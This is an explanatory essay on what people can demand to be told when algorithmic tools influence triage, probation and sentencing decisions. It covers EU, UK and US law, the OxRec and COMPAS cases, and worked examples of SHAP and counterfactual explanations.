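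Suppose a European hospital uses a triage tool covered by Article 86, and a woman waits three hours after the nurse assigns her to level 3. The hospital could write: "Software supported the nurse, who decided on the basis of your vital signs and main complaint." It could also write: "The software estimated a 12% chance that you would die or need intensive care. We set it to recommend level 2 at 15% or higher, so it recommended level 3. The nurse agreed because your oxygen level was stable." Both replies describe the tool's role and the main elements of the decision, but only the second gives her something to dispute, such as the 15% threshold or the nurse's reason for agreeing.

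The Act's recitals, which are non-binding explanatory notes, support the fuller reply. Recital 171 states that the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights, and a patient would find it difficult to challenge a level 3 without knowing how close they came to level 2. But the same recital applies the right to decisions based "mainly" on the system's output, so a hospital could argue that a nurse who looked at the recommendation and formed her own view owes no explanation.

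EU or national law can also restrict Article 86, which applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. On a generous reading, Article 86 covers the cut-off, because the tool's role was to apply one. It does not appear to cover the hospital's reasons for choosing 15% over 10%, because they are part of neither the tool's role nor the decision about this patient.

### The GDPR and decisions that a person signs off

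Since 2018, Article 15 of the GDPR has entitled people to a copy of their personal data, including any score a hospital has calculated about them. A patient can therefore check the age, blood pressure and diagnoses used to calculate a score and have mistakes corrected, whether or not a human made the final decision.

Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decision-making, and about its significance and likely consequences. This right is tied to Article 22, which restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. The word "solely" seems to exclude decision-support tools, since a nurse or judge makes the final decision.

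In *SCHUFA Holding* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union made the exclusion much narrower. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave it a negative assessment of her. When she asked how SCHUFA had scored her, it told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret and argued that lenders made the decisions. The Court held that calculating the score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the agency would owe no explanation because it had not made the decision, and the lender would be unable to give one because it did not know how the score worked.

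This problem closely resembles the one Article 86 leaves open for probation services and judges. It is uncertain how far the ruling extends to hospitals. A hospital that runs its own triage tool both holds the score and makes the decision, so the gap that worried the Court is smaller. A patient would also have to show that nurses draw strongly on the recommendation. A high agreement rate would not prove that, and hospitals rarely record the first impressions that could be used to calculate a switching rate.

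In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court explained what a person should receive once the right applies. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she could require an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every computational step is enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed if her data had been different, which is a counterfactual explanation. A company that claims a trade secret must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or court, which weighs the two sides' interests.

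A good counterfactual can reveal a cut-off. If a hospital tells a patient that one more abnormal vital sign would have moved her to level 2, she learns roughly how far she was from the cut-off, but not why the hospital put it there. The "principles actually applied" to her data are the rules that turned her data into a result, and they don't include a policy-maker's reasons for accepting one kind of error over another. The GDPR can therefore entitle her to learn the cut-off if her case meets the Article 22 test, but probably not the reasons for it.

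### Criminal justice and the Law Enforcement Directive

The GDPR does not apply when competent authorities use personal data to prevent, investigate or prosecute crimes or to carry out criminal penalties. The EU passed a separate directive for that work in 2016, partly because a suspect with full access to police data could obstruct an investigation. Because it is a directive, each member state has to implement it through its own law, which may protect people more strongly than the directive requires.

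Article 14 of the directive lets a person ask an authority whether it is using their data, why and on what legal basis, who has received the data and how long it will keep them. The person can also obtain the data and any available information about where the data came from. National law can limit access, for instance to protect an investigation. For data in a criminal case file, it can also make these rights subject to the rules of criminal procedure, so a defence lawyer's right to see the file may matter more than a data request.

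Article 14 lacks the GDPR's clause on "the logic involved". Article 11 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing and, where national law permits them, requires at least a right to human intervention. Only a recital mentions an explanation of the decision. The *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling interpreted the GDPR clause, so a defendant cannot simply apply it to Article 14.

The directive's access right is therefore most useful for catching factual errors, such as a wrong date of birth or someone else's conviction. It covers the facts in one person's case, but not the cut-off or the reasons for it.

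### The United Kingdom

When it left the EU, the UK kept both sets of data protection rules, with a UK version of the GDPR for hospitals and Part 3 of the Data Protection Act 2018 for criminal justice. It has no equivalent of Article 86. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote the rules on automated decisions, and their safeguards now apply only if a decision had no "meaningful human involvement". The affected person then has a right to receive information about the decision, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. British courts may take the *SCHUFA* ruling into account but do not have to follow it, so these safeguards may well not cover a score that strongly influences a nurse.

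The UK also has a public register. Under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, central government departments publish records of the algorithmic tools they use, including each tool's purpose, data and risks. These records describe the tool in general and do not explain individual results. A record can come closer to a justification than a letter to one patient does, but the standard does not require a department to defend its cut-off. On this point, individual rights in the UK are at best as informative as those in the EU. They may help someone find out the cut-off, but not the reasons for it.

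### OxRec, a Dutch probation tool

Three probation organisations in the Netherlands advise prosecutors and courts about suspects and convicted people. In every advisory case from 2018 until February 2026, they used OxRec, a tool developed by researchers at Oxford University. OxRec uses 13 characteristics, such as age, sex and substance misuse, to estimate the chance that someone will reoffend within two years. For offences of any kind, it labels a chance of 30% to 50% as medium and anything above that as high.

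The Dutch justice inspectorate investigated OxRec during 2025 and published its findings in *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026). The tool was unusually open by some standards. Its formulas and weights were in a scientific journal, and every advisory report stated that the officer had used OxRec and gave the percentage and the label. The inspectorate found 97 published court judgments that mentioned OxRec results. The probation organisations had not yet listed the tool in the government's public register of algorithms, but planned to do so before the end of 2025.

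The software, however, did not match the published tool. Programmers had swapped the formulas for prisoners and for people outside prison, so prisoners' scores came out too low and other people's too high. They had also classed anyone who had spent less than six months in prison as a non-prisoner, which cancelled out the swap for that group. Finally, they had entered the wrong weight for drug problems, 0.512 instead of 0.571. In the type of statistical model behind OxRec, a weight w multiplies the rate of reoffending by e^w, so a drug problem should have multiplied the rate by 1.77, but the software multiplied it by 1.67.

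Other faults came from how the Dutch organisations had adapted the tool. Its weights rest on data about Swedish prisoners from 2001 to 2009, but the Dutch version defined 11 of the 13 characteristics differently. For example, it counted voluntary work and childcare as having a job, while the Swedish version required paid work. The Dutch version left out severe mental illness by treating everyone as having none. It left out migration background by giving everyone 30.75% of the weight for it, because 30.75% of the Swedish prisoners had such a background. In a Dutch validation study, the chance that OxRec would rank a reoffender above a non-reoffender was 0.68, down from 0.75 in Sweden.

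To estimate the combined effect, the inspectorate ran through the possible combinations of inputs and compared the results with those of the tool as its developers intended it:

| Risk label | Any new offence | New violent offence |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

*Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026), the English version of the Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's press release, puts the share of wrong assessments at about a quarter. The inspectorate's report gives a figure of 21% for any new offence. Both figures are shares of simulated cases, and they may differ from the share of people who received a wrong label because some combinations of inputs are far more common among real defendants than others.

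The inspectorate also objected to two inputs, income and a score for the person's neighbourhood, because they may disadvantage people with a migration background. Gijs van Dijck, a law professor, had warned in 2020 that OxRec could lead to ethnic profiling. The probation organisations concluded that there was no discrimination and took no steps to measure or reduce it.

### The replies and the pause

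The inspectorate told the probation organisations about its first findings in July 2025. They began correcting the software and writing the missing privacy assessments, but kept using OxRec for another seven months. They had warned that stopping it would seriously disrupt their work. According to the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beslisnota beleidsreactie rapport Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026), a ministry memo, they needed time to prepare a responsible pause, which began on 12 February 2026, the day the report came out. Officers still assess the risk of reoffending, but without the tool and with checks such as review by a colleague. The ministry wants OxRec back in use once the improvements are complete, because it thinks the tool makes advice more consistent and efficient.

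In written answers to parliament, the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Coenradie* (2026), the state secretary for justice defended the tool's limited role. She relayed the probation service's view that OxRec is not decisive and serves as a "mirror" for the officer's own judgment. Asked whether anyone had demonstrably received a harsher punishment because of an algorithm, she answered no. Her answer is not very reassuring, because the inspectorate did not examine how OxRec affected the advice or how courts weighed it.

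The inspectorate's findings are also hard to reconcile with the comparison to a mirror. Officers had to give reasons only if they departed from OxRec's estimate, so agreeing with it took less work. In some situations the organisation encouraged them to adopt it, and an internal podcast claimed that an officer's judgment without OxRec was no better than tossing a coin. The software did not show officers the weights, so they could not tell which characteristics had produced a high score.

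### What a defendant could have found out

Suppose a man who has never been in prison reads "53%, high" in his advisory report, but the correct result was 47%, which is medium (the percentages are invented). He suspects something is wrong.

A request for his personal data would have shown him what the officer had entered. If his income was wrong, he could have had it corrected. But the fault was in the formula, so the result could have been wrong even if every entry was right. The inspectorate found the swap by examining the program code and its version history, and none of these laws clearly gives a defendant access to either.

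He did have one way to catch the error. An expert who had his 13 answers could have put them into the published formula for people outside prison and compared the result with the 53% in the report. The comparison would have been difficult because the expert would also have needed to know how the Dutch version handled the missing characteristics, but a difference of several percentage points would have been a reason to ask questions. The defects nevertheless went unnoticed for years. In the inspectorate's simulation, 75% of the estimates for any new offence were too low, and defendants have no reason to complain about an estimate that understates their risk.

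He might also have been able to demand the "logic involved", but that depends partly on which law governs OxRec. The inspectorate applied the GDPR and found a breach because nobody had written the privacy assessment that the law requires for such profiling. But the European Commission lists probation services among the law enforcement authorities in the AI Act, whose definition matches the one in the Law Enforcement Directive. If the directive applies, he has no explicit right to the logic. Under the GDPR, he would still have to show that the officer or the judge drew strongly on the score.

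Even if he had succeeded, the answer would probably have been wrong. The probation service believed that its software applied the published formula, so it would have described that formula in good faith. The explanation would have been intelligible but not faithful, because a different formula had produced the 53%. The Court's phrase "actually applied" gives the man a good legal argument for an accurate answer, but it cannot help him if nobody at the probation service knows what the software is doing.

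Under Article 86, he would have learned less about the calculation but perhaps more about the advice. An explanation of the tool's role could have revealed whether the officer first judged the risk to be medium and then changed her mind when she saw the score. No other right clearly entitles him to that information. But the probation service says OxRec is not an AI system because it does not keep learning while in use. If that is right, Article 86 does not apply.

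Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues (2026) examine this dispute in *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?*, a Dutch law journal article. They reject the probation service's reason, because the Act says only that an AI system "may" adapt after deployment. The definition does require a system to infer how to produce its output. The inspectorate considers that OxRec meets this requirement because a computer derived OxRec's weights from the records of 37,100 Swedish prisoners. Bijlsma and colleagues find this argument convincing at first sight but see a reason for caution. In the kind of regression behind OxRec, researchers decide in advance which characteristics count and how they combine, and the computer only estimates the weights. Many people would call that statistics, but computer scientists routinely describe equally simple methods as machine learning, so the label seems to depend partly on who is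 using the method.

Dutch probation officers also use three other tools for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences. The inspectorate does not consider these AI systems, because people devised their scoring rules. On that view, a man whom one of them labels "high risk" has no claim under Article 86, even if the label counts for just as much in court. A "high" risk starts at 19.6% in STATIC-99R, one of the three tools, but in OxRec it starts at 50% for offences of any kind and 30% for violent ones. Officers using STATIC-99R see the label without a percentage.

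None of the rights would clearly have obliged anyone to explain to the man with 53% why "high" starts at 50%, or why his neighbourhood should count against him. When a member of parliament asked which variables OxRec uses and why, the state secretary pointed to a list in an annex to the inspectorate's report. She also noted that the developers cite research linking the variables to reoffending. Such research does not settle whether a court should hold a person's neighbourhood against him. The probation service is now investigating whether the two disputed inputs discriminate, and the state secretary has said that the service will remove a variable only if the distinction it draws proves unjustified.

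## What can people in the United States demand to be told?

No federal law in the United States gives people a general right to an explanation when AI contributes to a decision about them. Patients rely on health regulations, most of which require information about decision-support tools to be given to clinicians. Defendants rely mainly on the constitutional guarantee of due process, which requires a fair procedure before the state takes away someone's liberty. Some states have added their own laws.

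### Software that a clinician can check

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and software can count as a device. Since 2016 a federal statute, the 21st Century Cures Act, has exempted decision-support software that meets four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as the trace from a heart monitor.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
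3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
4. Its purpose includes enabling the professional to "independently review the basis" for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on it.

The fourth condition comes close to a duty to explain, but a developer can avoid it by selling the product as a regulated device.

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the agency's current reading of the conditions. The agency issued this guidance on 29 January to replace a three-week-old version, which had replaced guidance from 2022. Critics of the 2022 guidance argued that it imposed conditions with no basis in the statute, according to *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a summary by the law firm Covington.

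FDA recommends that, to meet the fourth condition, developers describe the tool's purpose, intended patients and inputs in plain language. They should also explain how they built and tested the algorithm, what data they used and what results they got, so that clinicians can judge whether it suits their patients. For each patient, the software should show which inputs are missing or unexpected.

The FDA doesn't think software for urgent decisions can meet the fourth condition, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendation. It also expects time pressure to worsen automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a computer's suggestion. For example, a tool that predicts future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can avoid the device rules, but one that predicts a heart problem in the next 24 hours cannot. On that reasoning,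 emergency triage tools and early warning scores are probably devices. The exemption therefore gives developers little reason to explain the tools that clinicians have the least time to question. The FDA can still regulate those tools, but that does not give the patient an explanation.

A developer can follow all the recommendations and still not explain the trade-offs. In the invented triage example from the first section, the developer could tell the nurse which vital signs the model used and how accurate it was, without explaining why the cut-off for level 2 was 10% and not 15%. The patient could not use the guidance to demand even the information given to the nurse, because the guidance states that it establishes no rights for any person.

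### The certification rule and its repeal

Another federal body, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), certifies electronic health record systems. Hospitals and doctors need certified systems to earn higher Medicare payments and avoid cuts, so a certification rule can affect most of American medicine.

ONC's *What New CDS Regulation Means for You* (2024) describes a rule requiring certified systems, from 1 January 2025, to let clinicians see "source attributes", a set of facts about each decision-support tool. There were 31 for predictive tools, a category that included language models, and 13 for tools that follow fixed rules. They covered how developers had built, tested and evaluated a tool, including whether it used race, sex or disability as inputs and how it had performed in tests of fairness. Developers also had to analyse the risks of any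 predictive tool they supplied with their record system and publish a summary of how they managed those risks.

The rule had large gaps. A developer could enter "unknown" in some fields, and ONC advised clinicians to treat a missing answer as a warning about the tool's quality. Hospitals decided which staff could see the information, and no clinician had to read it. If a hospital built its own tool or bought one elsewhere, the developer of its record system had to provide the fields but did not have to fill them in.

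Patients could seek information about predictive tools indirectly through HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, which lets people obtain their own health records. ONC took the view that patients could generally use this right to obtain information about the use of a predictive tool in their care, including its source attributes. A patient in an emergency department could have learned that a tool had influenced her care, that it took her age into account, and how its developers had tested it for fairness. No field specifically required the developers to state how many false alarms they would accept to avoid missing one emergency. Because ONC said only "generally", a patient's right to this information could also be disputed, and a different office enforces HIPAA.

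In December 2025, ONC proposed removing these requirements, which its fact sheet *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* calls AI "model card" requirements. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports that the American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep them. ONC dropped many of its other proposals but adopted this one. According to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*, the final rule appeared on 28 October 2026 and takes effect on 28 December. It removes the source attributes and the duty to manage risks.

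ONC relied partly on developers' reports that most clinical users did not engage with the information. Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) recounts that hospitals and clinicians objected that the change would leave them to vet AI tools themselves. Both sides may be right. A doctor loses little when a screen she never opened is removed, but a hospital's purchasing team, a researcher or a patient's lawyer might have had more use for it.

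HIPAA still lets patients ask for what the hospital has, but a hospital will now have these facts only if the developer volunteers them or the hospital insists on them. Legal 500's *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) advises healthcare providers to review their contracts, because many capabilities that certification used to guarantee will depend on those contracts. ONC may return to AI oversight in its next rule.

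### The anti-discrimination rule

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 regulation applies the ban to "patient care decision support tools", which include paper flowcharts as well as software. Since May 2025, hospitals have had to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use inputs that measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using those tools.

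The regulation does not require a hospital to tell patients what it finds. A search for tools that use race as an input would also have missed the care-management tool that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, which was racially biased even though race was not one of its inputs. The general ban still covers that kind of harm, but a patient would have to discover it before complaining, and one patient's records would not reveal it.

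The repeal of the certification rule also weakens this one. The source attributes would have shown a hospital whether a tool from its record vendor used race or sex. When the government judges whether a hospital made reasonable efforts, it may consider whether the developer supplied such information, so a hospital that didn't receive it may have an easier defence.

### State laws on telling patients about AI

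Texas has the broadest duty of the state laws considered here. Since September 2025, practitioners there have had to tell patients when they use AI for diagnostic purposes, including treatment recommendations based on the patient's record. A second Texas law, in force since January 2026, requires healthcare providers to give a disclosure when they use an AI system in relation to a service or treatment, though in an emergency they can give it as soon as reasonably possible. However, the disclosure the law refers to is a statement that the person is interacting with AI, which suits a chatbot better than a triage score that only the nurse sees.

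California's rule is narrower. Since January 2025, clinics and hospitals that use generative AI to write to patients about their clinical information have had to include a disclaimer and explain how to reach a human. The rule does not apply if a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message. It also would not cover a triage recommendation, because that is not a message to the patient.

Much of the newer legislation concerns who makes the decision. KFF, a health policy research organisation, reports in *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* that eight states enacted laws in 2026 to stop health insurers from relying solely on AI to deny or reduce coverage. California also passed a law that requires health facilities to ensure that clinicians keep their independent judgment when they use clinical AI tools.

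None of these Texas or California disclosure duties requires anyone to explain a trade-off. A Texas doctor could comply with the first law by saying, "I used AI to help with your diagnosis." That might prompt the patient to ask questions, but the law does not require the doctor to know which kind of error the tool's makers tried harder to avoid.

### State v. Loomis

In 2013, prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, charged Eric Loomis with five offences, alleging that he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to lesser charges of attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent.

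The corrections department prepared a presentence report to give the judge information about Loomis. It included bar charts from COMPAS that showed him as high risk for pretrial reoffending, general reoffending and violent reoffending. When the judge ruled out probation, he mentioned the scores, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

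Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing on three due process grounds. He argued that he had a right to a sentence based on accurate information, but could not check the accuracy of his COMPAS score because its calculation was secret. He also argued that he had a right to an individualized sentence, whereas COMPAS compared him with a group. Finally, he objected that the tool took his sex into account.

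Northpointe, the developer, regarded COMPAS as a trade secret and would not disclose how it weighed the factors or turned them into scores. Loomis pointed to cases in which courts had held it unfair to sentence someone based on a report that the defendant could not see. The Wisconsin Supreme Court replied in 2016 that his situation was different, because he had the same report as the judge. He could check the answers and criminal history in it, and dispute the resulting score. That distinction is accurate but not very reassuring, because the judge didn't know how COMPAS had produced the score either.

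The court also rejected the other two arguments. It accepted that a sentence might not be individual enough if a COMPAS score were the deciding factor, but said judges could weigh the score alongside everything else they knew. It thought that including the defendant's sex made the predictions more accurate, and it found no proof that the judge had relied on sex in choosing the sentence.

The court therefore held that a judge may consider COMPAS at sentencing, within limits. The score must not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and the judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. But a judge may use the score as one factor in deciding whether the offender can be supervised safely in the community. This permitted use is difficult to separate from the forbidden one, since the usual alternative to supervision in the community is prison. Loomis's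 sentence stood, partly because the trial judge had said he would have imposed it without the scores. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

### What the written warnings tell a judge

The Wisconsin court also required any presentence report with a COMPAS score to carry five warnings. The table lists each warning with a question that the warning leaves unanswered.

| Required warning | What the judge still doesn't know |
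|---|---|
| The developer has relied on trade secrecy to withhold how COMPAS weighs factors and determines scores | Which facts about the defendant produced the score |
| Scores rest on group data, so they identify high-risk groups and not a particular high-risk person | What share of the people with this score reoffend |
| Some studies have questioned whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as higher risk | How big the difference is and how it was measured |
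| COMPAS uses a national comparison sample, and no study had yet validated it for Wisconsin | Whether scores in Wisconsin tend to be too high or too low |
| The tool was developed to help the corrections department with decisions after sentencing | How well it works at sentencing |

A judge who reads these warnings next to a score of 8 out of 10 has reason to trust the score less, but she cannot tell whether to treat the defendant as a 7 or a 3, or to ignore the score. The *Harvard Law Review* made a similar point in its 2017 comment on the case, arguing that the warnings do not convey how strong the criticisms of the tool are.

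The warning about minority offenders could even mislead her by persuading her to mark down every Black defendant's score. Whether that is the right response depends on which measure of fairness she adopts, as the dispute over the Broward County scores showed, and she cannot tell from the warning that she must choose one.

The defendant is not much better off. He can cite the warnings to argue that the court should not rely much on the score, which may help him. To show that the score is wrong, he would need the tool's weights or an independent way to reproduce the calculation. A few figures from a validation study, such as the rate of new arrests at each score and the false positive rate for each group, would help both of them more than the five warnings do.

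### State v. Walls and the Idaho statute

A 2017 Kansas decision went further in giving a defendant access to his own assessment. The trial court used the LSI-R to help set the conditions of John Walls's probation. When he asked to see the full assessment, the court gave him only a summary of his scores. The Kansas Court of Appeals held that this violated due process because Walls could not challenge the accuracy of information the trial court relied on.

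*Walls* and *Loomis* conflict less than they seem to. Walls won access to the details of his own assessment, while Loomis already had the questions and answers in his report and wanted to know how COMPAS turned them into a score. The Kansas ruling may still be more useful in practice, because the LSI-R mostly adds up 54 items. A defendant who can see how the assessor scored each item can largely reconstruct the total, but he would not learn why a particular total leads to stricter supervision. The ruling is also unpublished, so other Kansas courts do not have to follow it.

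Since July 2019, an Idaho statute has let anyone there inspect, audit and test the data and documents that developers used to build or validate a pretrial risk tool, along with the written policies on its use. If a court considers such a tool in a criminal case, the parties can also review all the calculations and data behind the defendant's score. The statute bars developers and users from citing trade secrecy in a lawsuit to withhold the materials used to build or validate the tool.

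Idaho's statute offers the best chance of uncovering a trade-off of any legal rule discussed in this section. A defence lawyer could use the validation data to calculate false positive and false negative rates at different cut-offs, and the written policies might show which score triggers detention. But nobody has to record why they chose that score. The statute also covers only pretrial tools, so it would not have helped Loomis, whose dispute was about sentencing.

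### Court rules and state law in 2025 and 2026

Virginia passed a law in 2025 that requires a human to make decisions on pretrial release, sentencing and parole. Any use of an AI-based tool is subject to the challenges and objections that existing law permits. This confirms that defendants may object, but it doesn't give them any new information to support an objection. It is unclear whether Virginia's own pretrial instrument, which adds up points, counts as AI.

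In July 2025, California's Judicial Council, which makes rules for the state's courts, required every court that allows generative AI to adopt a policy on its use. The policy must require the court to disclose when a work it gives the public consists entirely of AI output. The rule does not cover conventional risk scores.

A federal judicial committee asked for comments between August 2025 and February 2026 on a proposed rule of evidence for machine-generated output. A party that offers such output without an expert witness would have to show that the output meets the reliability standard for expert testimony. The rule would do little for defendants who want to challenge risk scores, because courts use those scores in bail and sentencing hearings, where the federal rules of evidence mostly do not apply.

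### Trade secrets and protective orders

Developers have a reasonable commercial argument for secrecy. Collecting data, fitting a model and testing it all cost money, and a competitor who obtained the weights could sell much the same tool without those costs. If courts forced disclosure in every case, companies might invest less in better tools. Developers can also argue that defendants would game a published formula. COMPAS relies partly on defendants' own answers, so a defendant who knew which answers raised the score could lie.

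The argument that disclosure would let defendants game a tool is weaker for criminal history and age, because defendants cannot change them and officials can check them. The Public Safety Assessment uses only such information, and its weights are public.

A protective order is the usual answer to the commercial argument. The judge orders the company to show the formula, and if necessary the program code, to the defence lawyer and an expert, who may not share it or use it outside the case. Courts do this routinely in civil cases, including disputes between direct competitors. The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler argued in *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018) that it makes little sense to give criminal defendants less access than business rivals, since a defendant is far less likely to want to copy the product and sell it.

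Criminal law has a precedent for this. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court ordered access under a protective order to the source code of TrueAllele, a program for analysing mixed DNA samples. Prosecutors wanted to use its results in a murder trial. A sentencing judge could make the same kind of order for a risk score, although *Pickett* concerned trial evidence, which is subject to stricter rules on reliability.

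Access to the code would matter because a published formula isn't always the one the software runs, as the Dutch probation service found with OxRec. But a protective order covers only one case. The defendant needs a lawyer to request it and funding for an expert, and most bail hearings are over before either could be arranged. An expert who found swapped formulas might also need the court's permission to warn other defendants.

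The trade-offs need much less protection than the formula. A developer could publish the share of people arrested again at each score, and the error rates at each cut-off, without revealing the formula's weights. Where a court system or corrections department chose the cut-off, the reasons for that choice are not the developer's secret.

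## Does explaining one person's score reveal the trade-offs behind it?

Most of these laws let whoever must give an explanation choose its form. Feature attributions and counterfactual explanations, which both describe a single person's result, are obvious choices because software can produce them for almost any model without disclosing the formula.

### A feature attribution by hand

Take a triage tool with only two inputs, heart rate and age, that predicts whether a patient will need intensive care. These are its predictions (all the figures in this example are invented):

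| | Under 65 | 65 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Normal heart rate | 1% | 3% |
| Fast heart rate | 5% | 15% |

A woman of 70 arrives with a fast heart rate, so the tool puts her risk at 15%. The most popular way to divide that figure between the inputs is SHAP, which is based on Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced it in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. SHAP starts from a base value, the prediction we would make if we knew nothing about her. In practice, this is the average prediction for a comparison group. If the group has equal numbers of patients in each cell of the table, the base value is (1 + 3 + 5 + 15) / 4 = 6%.

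We then add her details one at a time. Patients with a fast heart rate average 10%, so adding her heart rate first raises the prediction by 4 points, and adding her age raises it by another 5. In the other order, her age raises the prediction by 3 points, to the 9% average for patients of 65 or over, and her heart rate raises it by 6. Each input's Shapley value is its average over the two orders:

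heart rate = (4 + 6) / 2 = 5 points

age = (5 + 3) / 2 = 4 points

The hospital can now tell her that her risk of 0.15 consists of a base of 0.06, plus 0.05 for her heart rate and 0.04 for her age. For a tool with M inputs, the general formula for input i is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here S is a set of inputs that we add before i, |S| is the number of inputs in it, and v(S) is the average prediction once we know those inputs. The sum runs over every possible S, and the first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly those inputs come before i. Ten inputs can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways, so software often estimates the answer from a sample.

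Lundberg and Lee showed that SHAP is the only way of dividing a prediction among its inputs that meets three reasonable conditions. The contributions must add up to the prediction, a missing input must get nothing, and an input's share must not fall when the model changes to rely on it more. That is a good argument for using SHAP to divide up a prediction, but none of the conditions concerns what a hospital does with the prediction afterwards.

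### Two hospitals with the same tool

Hospital A flags patients with a risk of 10% or more, and hospital B flags those with a risk of 20% or more. The woman sees a doctor at once at A but waits at B. Both hospitals can give her the same accurate attribution, because the tool finishes its prediction before either hospital applies its cut-off. Yet by the cut-off formula, A treats a missed emergency as nine times as bad as a false alarm, and B treats it as four times as bad.

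A hospital could instead calculate an attribution for the flag itself. At A, the tool flags only the woman's group out of the four, so the base value is 25% and each input contributes 37.5 points. At B, the tool flags none of the groups, so the base value and every contribution are zero. These numbers distinguish the two hospitals, but only roughly. Cut-offs of 6% and 15% would both give A's numbers, though the first implies that a missed emergency is about 16 times as bad as a false alarm and the second implies that it is about 6 times as bad.

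A counterfactual explanation reveals more. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) describes how the software searches for a similar case in which the decision would have been different. Hospital A could tell the woman, "If you had been under 65, your risk would have been 5% and we would not have flagged you." She then knows that the cut-off is above 5% and no higher than 15%. Suppose the tool also has a category for heart rates above 130, which nobody in the comparison group had, and predicts a 22% risk for someone of her age in that category. Hospital B could tell her that it would have flagged her with a heart rate that high, so she would learn that its cut-off is above 15% and no higher than 22%. A tool that uses exact heart rates could narrow these ranges.

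So a counterfactual can show how far she was from the cut-off, but because it is based on her data alone, it doesn't show why B chose 20% or who is worse off under each cut-off. If B lowered its cut-off to 10%, patients below 10% would wait longer while staff attended to more false alarms. If B keeps its cut-off at 20%, the harm falls on patients with risks between 10% and 20% who do get worse.

The hospital also has some choice about which counterfactual to give. At A, the tool would also not have flagged her if her heart rate had been normal. A hospital that feared a complaint about age discrimination could mention only the heart rate.

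### Correct contributions to the wrong target

An attribution also doesn't show whether a tool predicts the right outcome. The care-management tool, for example, used cost as a stand-in for need. An attribution for one of the Black patients it ranked too low might have read, "You had few hospital visits last year, which lowered your score." That explanation would have been faithful, because few visits do predict low costs, but it would not have revealed that the error was in choosing to predict cost.

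Seeing the inputs might still have helped a careful doctor become suspicious, since past spending counted for a lot and a serious illness for little. But researchers had to compare the scores and health of nearly 50,000 patients to discover the racial gap, because one patient's attribution cannot show how ill other people with the same score are.

### Conflicting explanations of the same case

Even as an account of the prediction, an attribution depends on the comparison group. Suppose the hospital compares the woman only with other patients of 65 or over. The base value becomes 9%, her heart rate contributes 6 points and her age contributes nothing. Both attributions are correct, but the first explains why her risk is higher than the average patient's, and the second explains why it is higher than the average older patient's. A patient who receives only the second could wrongly conclude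 that the tool ignores her age.

Different methods can also explain the same prediction differently. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) describes LIME, the main alternative to SHAP. LIME creates many slightly altered versions of a patient, gets the model's prediction for each, and fits a simple weighted sum of the inputs to those predictions, counting the versions closest to the real patient most heavily. The weights in the sum are the explanation, but unlike SHAP values, they do not add up to the prediction. They also depend on how closeness is defined, and LIME's short list of inputs may leave out something clinically important.

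In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) measured how often explanation methods conflict. They trained a neural network to reproduce COMPAS's high-risk and low-risk labels from seven facts about each of 4,937 defendants, then explained its predictions with six methods. They compared pairs of explanations by rank correlation, which is 1 if both put the inputs in the same order and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the correlation was negative for at least several defendants.

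The researchers also interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had encountered such conflicts in their work. In 86% of responses to a separate survey, people either settled conflicts with an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to settle them. The interviewees worked in technology and finance, so hospital and court analysts may behave differently, but nothing suggests that they have a better rule.

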